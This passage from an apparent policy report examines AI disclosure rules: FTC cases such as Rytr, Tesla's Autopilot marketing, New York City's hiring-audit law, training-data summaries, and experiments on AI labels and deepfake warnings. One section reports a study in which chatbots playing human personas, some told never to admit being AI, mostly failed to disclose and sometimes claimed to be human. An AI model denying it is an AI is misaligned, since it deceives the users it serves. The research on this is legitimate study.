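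The schemes' operators also accepted bans on selling business opportunities. The bans may protect future customers better than the refunds protect past ones, since Passive Scaling had so easily become FBA Machine. But the cases provide little evidence of whether disclosure rules improve honest firms' claims about AI. Counting these cases as AI enforcement overstates how often the FTC examines how well an AI product works.

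### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

Rytr's writing assistant could produce a detailed customer review from a product name and a choice of tone. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the details had nothing to do with the user's experience and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive. Under the settlement, Rytr could no longer sell a service for writing reviews.

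Ferguson and Holyoak voted against the case. They argued that the harm was speculative because the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a generated review or relied on one, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*. The majority thought large numbers of fake reviews were likely enough to justify action. Both positions have some force. A review generator can help a customer write up a sincere opinion, but a subscriber who generates tens of thousands of reviews probably has not tried all the products reviewed.

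In December 2025, a year after the FTC's order against Rytr became final, the agency set it aside by two votes to none. The FTC said that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened a young industry. Without a violation, it reasoned, the order brought consumers no benefit that could justify the burden. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that this was the first order the agency changed under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told it to review past orders for such burdens.

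Firms still may not lie about their AI after the reversal. The FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that exaggerate what their software can do, which nobody had accused Rytr of doing. The agency also still pursues suppliers. Fleischaker describes several recent actions against vendors that gave resellers deceptive sales pitches or marketing material. Those vendors supplied the false claims themselves, whereas Rytr supplied a tool that customers might use to write them. The reversal removed protection from shoppers who read reviews, most of whom had never heard of Rytr.

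### The proposed policy on altered outputs

Under a policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026, companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with legislation in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. An executive order of December 2025 had asked the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

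The theory is easiest to defend when a company has promised unaltered results. Suppose a vendor tells employers that its hiring software ranks applicants only by predicted job performance, but adjusts the rankings to comply with a state law against discrimination. An employer who relied on that promise has not received what the vendor described. The vendor could fix this by disclosing the adjustment.

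Without such a promise, it is much less clear who has been deceived. Developers often change their models' outputs, for instance to make them more polite or to block dangerous instructions, and few users can think they are seeing raw predictions. An adjustment may also make a score more accurate if the original model underrated some applicants. In this example, the FTC would be protecting the employer who buys the rankings, while the state law protects the applicants being ranked. Vendors that sell nationally could face a state penalty for leaving the scores alone and a federal case for changing them. Clear disclosure ought to reduce the risk of a federal case, since a customer who knows about the adjustment is not misled by it.

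### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla sold driver-assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", while warning owners to watch the road and be ready to take over. Nearly everyone who hears of the features hears those names, but the warnings mostly reach people who already have the car.

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving them the systems' names but not the car brands or any description. Among those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent of the "Autopilot" group thought it would be safe to nap. All five systems required the driver's full attention, so the survey is good evidence that the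 name alone gives people the wrong idea. It can't show whether the warnings correct it, because respondents weren't shown any.

A later survey by the same institute, in 2022, is more relevant because its roughly 600 respondents regularly used such systems and had therefore had the chance to see the warnings. Some 42 per cent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 53 per cent of users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Many owners were evidently overconfident despite the warnings. The name cannot be the whole explanation, because Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot but a higher share of overconfident users. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, and using a system that usually works may increase people's trust in it more than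 any name does.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over the names of its driver-assistance features and a statement on its website that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla pointed to its disclaimers. The department answered that a disclaimer does not cure a misleading claim it contradicts, much as the FTC treats fine print under a false headline. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing instead.

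Tesla objected that no customer had come forward in the case to report a problem. It had already renamed the more advanced system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and in February 2026 the department announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. This outcome came more than three years after the department filed its case. It gave future buyers a more accurate description of the features but did not compensate people who had paid for them under the old names.

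The *Benavides* lawsuit concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and the company argued that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee accepted fault, but testified that he had trusted the technology too much and expected the car to brake for an obstacle. In August 2025 a federal jury held him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against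 the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The way the jury split the blame suggests that written warnings matter to some degree. McGee knew he had to pay attention, and the jurors gave him most of the blame. They also found that Tesla had designed the system defectively and failed to warn adequately. One verdict isn't enough to separate the effect of the name "Autopilot" from that of the design, which let a driver use the system on a road it was not meant for. Warnings that drivers have to remember are least effective when a driver reaches for a phone. A car that slowed down when it detected the driver looking away would protect people regardless of what they had read.

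Tesla's share of the verdict, about $243 million, is roughly a thousand times what DoNotPay and Air AI together had to pay. The sums are not directly comparable, because most of Tesla's share is punitive damages and the rest compensates for a death and a severe injury. The claim succeeded under product-liability law, which let the victims sue even though they had not bought anything from Tesla or relied on anything it said.

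## Compliance audits: whether required AI notices are published

People who have looked for AI notices often couldn't tell whether a missing one broke the law, even though mandated disclosures ought to be easier to police than advertising claims, since anyone can check online whether a company has posted a required notice.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions in New York City. An employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The auditor must be independent. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the employer must post a summary of the results "clearly and conspicuously"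 on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request a different selection process. The employer can usually refuse that request, unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles the candidate to an alternative.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. It also doesn't require the audit to check whether the software picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

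New York City began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

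The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed to applicants. But employers must post audit reports on their websites, and those were nearly as rare as the notices. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later tried to collect every public audit under the law and found 44 reports by November 2024, in a city with a very large number of employers.

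### Why a missing notice may be lawful

The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Two employers can use the same ranking software and have different obligations under the law. If one bases its decisions 40 per cent on the software's score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on the applicant's CV, the law covers it because the score has the most weight. If the other gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 30 per cent, it has no obligations to applicants under the law, even though the software may be just as biased. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, and applicants can't see the weights.

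Wright and colleagues list seven reasons a search might find nothing. The table's second column shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| Reason | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use such software | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its software is covered |
| It has decided that its software isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
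| It had an audit done but is keeping the results private | Yes |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since they must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that have complied but not those that have broken the law. The 5 per cent posting rate therefore doesn't show that the other 95 per cent broke the law. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check.

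The documents employers did post were of little use to applicants. Students who failed to find an audit report had clicked through 19 pages on average, and many of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were something else, such as diversity statements. There were only 13 different reports among the 18, because some employers posted the same report as their software supplier. None explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. One employer introduced its audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its software.

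The published results also look too good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Another employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The evidence for selective publication is indirect, but employers have a clear motive. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit that uses the published figures could cost much more, so an employer with a bad result may be safer breaking the disclosure law.

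Even an honest report can leave out the people most at risk, because auditors are allowed to omit any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. They left a fifth of the ratios out of the reports for this reason, and most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

### How the city checked

The city's department can ask employers for information that students can't get. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had found one problem in the public postings of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

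The department relied mainly on complaints, and a person who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. The city's 311 helpline also misrouted 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls, so people who did call might not have reached the right office. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the hiring tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions among the priorities. More staff would help the department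 catch employers that hide a covered tool, but wouldn't help applicants whose employer gives the interview slightly more weight than the software, because the law doesn't cover software used that way.

### Labels inside hospital software

The US health department's HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, requires a more detailed disclosure aimed at professional readers. It applies to certified electronic health-record software that includes predictive tools, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Since January 2025, the software has had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool its developer supplies. These include the tool's purpose, the uses to avoid, the data behind it, the steps taken to make it fair, and how well it performed in tests.

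As written, this is much closer to quality disclosure than New York's impact ratios are. A doctor who learns that nobody tested a sepsis tool on children can decide not to rely on it for a child. But the label can meet the legal requirements and still lack the most useful facts. For example, the developer may mark results from tests on outside data as unavailable if none exist. If a hospital gets a tool from another company, the developer of the record software has to provide a place for the facts but doesn't have to find them.

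The label is also hard for outsiders to audit because it sits inside the hospital's software, unlike the employers' websites that a team of students checked. The most important evidence is whether clinicians open the label and whether hospitals reject tools because of it, and that would have to come from hospitals and software companies.

In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the requirement, as part of a plan to reduce the burden on developers by removing or revising more than half of its certification criteria. The burden is real, since someone has to write and update 31 entries for every tool. But the label could be useful even if few doctors open it. A hospital's purchasing committee might read it once, before thousands of patients are exposed to the tool, and a count of doctors' clicks would not include that reading. Without the label, a hospital can still ask a supplier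 for the same facts, though a small hospital has less power to insist on an answer.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 is easier to comply with than either of these rules, because it only requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues argue that such laws rest on three fallacies, which they describe as gaps. The specification gap occurs when a law requires companies to disclose the wrong facts for its goal. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and anyone's ability to make companies post accurate information. The impact gap is between publishing the information and changing what developers or the public do.

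Much of the specification gap in California came from compromise. The bill first required "a description" of the data. After companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, lawmakers changed the wording to "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give general ranges instead of exact figures. They also limited the law to generative AI, although a labour federation had supported the bill out of concern about AI systems that evaluate workers.

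OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted notices when the law took effect in 2026. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, information from users and staff, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It says the datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic posted the most detailed document and tried to cover each item in the law. A novelist could not learn from any of the three whether a particular book was in the data, which supports the first part of the argument.

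They give less support to the second part. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, but the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, compared with up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching the EU AI Act's transparency rules. Three of the largest developers posted notices anyway. Another, Elon Musk's xAI, sued to block the law, which suggests it did not think the law could safely be ignored. Smaller developers may behave differently, and these examples are not a systematic count.

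The enforcement argument is stronger for accuracy, because nobody outside OpenAI can check its list against the data. Food labels can be checked, yet when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap. A novelist who sued under the unfair-competition law would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, not by the use of the book. Even then, the novelist could win only restitution or an order for the developer to comply. The novelist could win more through a copyright claim, and developers know that a frank disclosure could provide evidence for one.

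Google's phrase "may include" illustrates the impact gap. Shen and colleagues point out that after US food companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much carried less risk than declaring too little. An AI developer can protect itself in the same way by saying that its data may include everything the law covers. If every developer does this, the disclosures won't help a customer who wants a model trained without copyrighted books, and there may be no such model to buy.

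xAI's lawsuit makes a similar complaint from the other side. The company argues that the law forces it to speak and gives competitors a "roadmap" to its trade secrets, while doing little for consumers. It is hard to see what a competitor could learn from OpenAI's summary. If summaries that vague satisfy the law, the trade-secret argument is weak, but so is the case that the law helps the public. If the law demands more detail, both become stronger.

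Shen and colleagues recommend writing the documents for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries, since few consumers would read a full account of a model's data. They also recommend a standard format, a single website for all the documents and one agency with enough money to enforce the rules. The European Commission has already issued a template for the summaries required under EU law. A common format would at least let a researcher compare developers and notice what each has left out, which is difficult with three documents of different lengths on three websites.

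### Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI

A chatbot's answer about itself can change with its instructions, unlike a written notice, which stays the same for every reader. Gausen and colleagues, who mostly work at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked six models 20 versions of the same question, such as "Are you a human?" The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, Hume's EVI, and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They also asked GPT-4o and EVI the questions aloud, in six synthetic voices.

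Before each question, the model received one of 35 system prompts, the background instructions that a company gives a model and users normally don't see. Five described a helpful assistant. The other 30 gave the model a human name, sex and age. Some of these also told it never to break character, and others told it never to say it was an AI. The researchers repeated each combination of question and prompt ten times, so each model answered 20 × 35 × 10 = 7,000 written questions.

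Only a clear statement that the model was an AI counted as disclosure. One model avoided the question by calling it "kinda deep for me", which counted as a failure, as did outright lies. GPT-4o graded the answers. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the grades by hand and disagreed with two.

| Instructions to the model | Written answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Often almost 100%, with EVI much lower |
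| Play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| Play a named person and never break character | Lower still |
| Play a named person and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The second row matters most for honest companies. A business may give its phone assistant a name and an age to make it friendlier, without intending to deceive anyone, but the assistant may then tell callers it is human. Adding a 200-word description of the character's personality generally reduced disclosure further. A business could perhaps avoid much of the problem by not inventing a person, though the study didn't test a plain job title, such as "You are a customer-service agent".

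The researchers added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the instructions, but this did not reliably increase disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed more often in every voice condition, but in writing it improved only when it was playing an ordinary assistant. EVI disclosed more often in writing and hardly changed in speech. If the rest of the prompt told the models to hide that they were AI, disclosure rates stayed below 25 per cent and were often zero. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to disclose, or to add a filter that detects the question and corrects the answer.

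A failed test doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The EU AI Act and California's BOT Act give little guidance on what a model should say in conversation, so a website might satisfy them with an on-screen label while its chatbot claims to be human. The labels on Claude and Character.AI that the researchers examined were in small type. Phone calls have no on-screen label, so the answer to a direct question matters more. All the questions were in English and each conversation lasted one turn, whereas real callers may keep asking. Newer models have replaced most of the six models tested, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

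### Whether the notices helped anyone

The number of published notices can stay low even when a disclosure law helps applicants. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs because of Local Law 144, though it still uses them elsewhere. It has no audit to post, so a count of notices cannot distinguish it from an employer that is hiding one. If 100 employers used biased software and 40 dropped it to avoid an audit, the law might have helped applicants to those 40 without producing any new public documents.

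It might also have harmed them, because people now make the decisions that the software used to make, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure those people's bias. An applicant who finds an impact ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether a human recruiter would be more or less biased.

To find out whether the law reduces discrimination, researchers would need to know who applied and who was selected, both at employers that use the software and at those that have stopped. Because hiring changes for many other reasons, they would also need data from before and after July 2023, and from similar employers outside New York. The city requires none of this data, and employers have little reason to volunteer it. For hospital labels, the equivalent evidence would be a change in which tools hospitals buy or in how often doctors follow bad predictions. For chatbots, it would be whether callers who hear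 "I am an AI" share less private information or avoid fraud, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

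## Experiments: what people do when told about an AI system

To test whether a disclosure changes what people do, researchers can give it to some participants and withhold it from others. Information about how well AI systems work has helped people choose better systems. Notices that people are dealing with AI, or with something AI made, have had weaker and less predictable effects, and some notices may do harm.

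### A lemons market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) turned the lemons problem into a game in *When Life Gives You AI*. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and a wrong one earned nothing.

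A good system gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 15 per cent. (One passage of the paper gives 15 per cent as the bad systems' error rate, but the payoffs fit only if it is their accuracy.) Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

The groups also saw different amounts of information:

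- **No disclosure:** participants saw only the systems' names.
- **Partial disclosure:** they also saw each system's accuracy in earlier tests, which was about 90 or 65 per cent. Every good system had the high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data made them fail outside the tests.
- **Full disclosure:** they saw the test accuracy and the quality of the training data, which together identified every good system. Only one group of 30 people had this much information, and nine of its ten systems were bad. The other six groups had 50 people each.

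The pool with six bad systems shows how a flawed score can still be useful. From earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people answering alone would be right 55 per cent of the time, and so earn 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a bad one 4.5. Without disclosure, a participant who picks a system at random has a 40 per cent chance of getting a good one, so the expected gain over answering alone is:

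0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins

Now suppose the participant can see which systems have a high-accuracy badge. All four good systems have one, and so do two of the six bad ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a system with a badge is good:

(0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × ⅓) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 67 per cent

Counting the systems gives the same answer, because four of the six with badges are good. The expected gain from using a system with a badge is ⅔ × 27 + ⅓ × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins. Using AI now gains coins on average instead of losing them, although a third of the systems with badges are bad.

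### What participants did with the information

The table shows how many more coins participants earned per ten decisions than those who saw only names. A difference of thirty coins equals one extra correct answer.

| Bad systems out of ten | Gain with partial disclosure | Gain with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | No test |
| 6 | 24 | No test |
| 9 | 8 (not statistically significant) | 91 |

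Partial disclosure improved results by about one correct answer in ten when three or six systems were bad. Participants who saw the accuracy scores used AI about as often as the others, but they picked bad systems less often. The scores did not make them better at judging whether to use AI at all, including when they would have done better by themselves.

The scores helped much less when nine systems were bad. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the information harder to use, but the mix of systems also explains some of the drop. One good system and three bad ones had high scores, so even a careful participant who chose among those four would usually get a bad one. The best response was to ignore the AI systems, but participants with partial or no disclosure still delegated about a third of their decisions to them.

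Experience was a poor substitute for disclosure. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but their repeated estimates of how many of the ten systems were bad hardly improved. They guessed too high when three systems were bad and too low when six or nine were.

Participants with full disclosure could always find a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, but they used AI for only about 58 per cent of their decisions. On average, they earned 147 fewer coins than they would have by always using the good system, a loss of nearly a fifth. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not measure any of them.

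They also suggest that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than exhaustive reporting. Their results support this only in part. A simple score may be easier for a regulator to enforce, but in the one pool where they tried both levels, full disclosure raised the earnings of the people who received it by 91 coins, compared with 8 for partial disclosure.

The experiment probably shows disclosure at its best. The scores were honest, and the researchers told participants how often a bad system would have a high score. Buyers of Workado's AI detector had no such help when they read that it was 98 per cent accurate. The badge would have been useless if all six bad systems in the middle pool had obtained one, because the chance that a system with a badge was good would have fallen back to 40 per cent.

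Prices were also fixed, and sellers could not respond to disclosure by improving their systems, leaving the market or training for the test. A wrong answer about skin cancer cost a participant ten pence. The bad systems were unusually bad, doing no better on yes-or-no questions than a coin toss, so avoiding them was worth more than avoiding an ordinary mediocre product. The experiment may understate what people can learn without disclosure, because real customers often use the same product for months.

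### What Article 50 requires

European law covers identity disclosure much more than scores of this kind. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic but false image, recording or video, must disclose that it is artificial. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

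AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, note that the Act does not explicitly regulate most uses of AI in journalism, so news organizations largely decide for themselves what to disclose.

### Labels on persuasive messages

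One hope for AI labels is that they will make readers more careful with political messages written by a machine. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing about the author.

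The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95 per cent confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96), a difference that could easily be chance. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect. About 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so inattention can't explain the result.

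Readers who were persuaded by messages labeled as AI-written may not have made a mistake. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and an argument for paying athletes is no weaker because software wrote it. The word "expert" may also have made the AI sound more trustworthy. A label might matter more on messages full of emotional stories or falsehoods, which this experiment did not include, and less on subjects such as abortion, where people already have firm views. Older participants, however, responded less to messages with the AI label than to the same messages with the human one.

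Other experiments have found that AI labels affect people's judgments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them, especially compared with a human expert. In another, people who learned that their advice came from an AI rated its source as less competent, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. Studies that ask people to rate a source may therefore overestimate how much a label changes people's behavior.

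### Less trust in people who disclose

People who disclose that they used AI can lose trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when people explained that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output.

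Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI for the work is legitimate. They found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar "AI penalty" in an experiment with 547 participants, both for messages that AI wrote and for messages that a person wrote with its help.

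In the theory of unravelling, sellers of good products disclose because buyers reward them for it. In these experiments disclosure lowered trust, so people have a reason to stay silent unless they expect someone to find out. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. Suppose clients' trust in a designer is 100, and falls to 80 if the designer discloses or 60 if someone else reveals it. The 20 per cent drop comes from the experiments, and the other figures are assumed for illustration. If the chance of exposure is *p*, a silent designer can expect an average trust of 100 − 40*p*, which is higher than the 80 from disclosing whenever *p* is below one half.

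AI use is often hard to detect, so a designer who cared only about clients' trust would usually not disclose it, and honest designers could lose work to those who didn't disclose. A disclosure mandate would make competition fairer only if someone checked compliance.

The fall in trust does not necessarily protect anyone. Students have good reason to trust the grades less if the professor's AI grades badly, but if it grades more consistently than the professor does, the notice may lead them to distrust accurate grades. A notice that includes the AI's error rate would help students tell which case applies.

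### How much detail news readers want

Prajod and colleagues tested whether a more detailed notice would reassure people who read AI-assisted news. They analysed the responses of 34 people, who first read four short articles without a notice. Some then read eight articles with one-line notices, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The others read eight with detailed notices, which listed the AI's tasks, stated that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

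Participants could spend a token to see the source behind an article, and they believed they had only a few tokens. They also decided whether to subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

| | No notice | One-line notice | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
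| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notices reduced trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Subscriptions fell from 50 to 28 per cent overall, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, although the drop for outlets that used AI heavily was significant. With so few participants, a handful of different decisions could have changed these results. Everyone also read the articles without notices first, so some of the changes could be due to boredom or practice.

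Readers may have been put off by what the detailed notice told them about AI's role rather than by its length. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only "an extra layer" in the editing process, while the detailed notice listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, so its readers learned that AI had done more. If that was why some of them declined to subscribe, the notice served its purpose, because people who did not want AI-written news could avoid paying for it. When the researchers showed participants both versions, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one.

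The increase in source checks is also encouraging because it means some readers responded to the notices by looking for evidence. In interviews, though, more participants said they checked because of interest in the topic than because of trust.

Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people but excluded six who had not noticed or read the notice in at least one session. The notices were at the top of the articles, and the researchers had asked everyone to read them. Nobody gives such instructions on a real news site, so a larger share of readers there probably misses the notices.

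### Warnings about deepfakes

A warning that a video is fake should have more effect than a label on a sound argument, because a faked video confession is not evidence of guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky tested such warnings in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026).

In the 275-person experiment, participants watched a video in which a fictional official named John Carter admitted to taking a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor. In the control group's version, background noise drowned out the confession. The table shows the share of people who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

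| What participants saw | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning about this particular video | 47.1% |
| Video with the confession drowned out | 10.4% |

The specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence: (86.5 − 47.1) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4) ≈ 52 per cent. In the 223-person experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer admitting to eating meat, a specific warning cut the share of people who believed the confession from 87.5 to 56 per cent. Across the three experiments, 45 to 54 per cent of those who said they knew the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

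Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may explain part of this. Some participants may have judged Carter guilty in the way that someone watching a crime film judges a character guilty, while knowing that an actor is playing the part. Participants also had little else to base an answer on, although they could choose "impossible to say".

Larger experiments gave a similar result. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments about a fictional hit-and-run, each of which recruited 1,250 people. In a deepfake video, a supposed witness accused a local politician of being the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but people who saw the warning and the video still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. In the experiment that also varied the witness's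 reputation, even a warning combined with a voiceover saying that the witness had been convicted of fraud only roughly halved the video's effect.

One possible explanation is that people dislike gaps in a story. Viewers who reject the accusation may keep using it because they have no other answer to who was driving. If so, a correction that names the real driver should work better than a warning alone. Warnings on social media may work less well than these did, because participants in the experiments saw the warning by itself for at least five seconds.

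Warnings can also make people doubt genuine videos. Clark and Lewandowsky found that the general warning made people who watched the real recording less sure of Carter's guilt, but did not make viewers of the deepfake more likely to recognize it as fake. When the researchers falsely described the real recording as a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty because of it fell from 90 to 66 per cent. A politician caught on camera could benefit by persuading a platform to mislabel the footage as a deepfake.

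Viewers can't easily check whether a warning is right. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that warnings did not help people spot a video's flaws by looking more closely, so they had to trust whoever issued the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings and labelling a particular video only when it is certain that the video is fake.

### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

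Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, pose a different problem because their users generally know they are talking to software. New York nevertheless requires a reminder every three hours. California requires such regular reminders only for users the company knows to be minors. The hope is that users who remember that a chatbot has no feelings will depend on it less.

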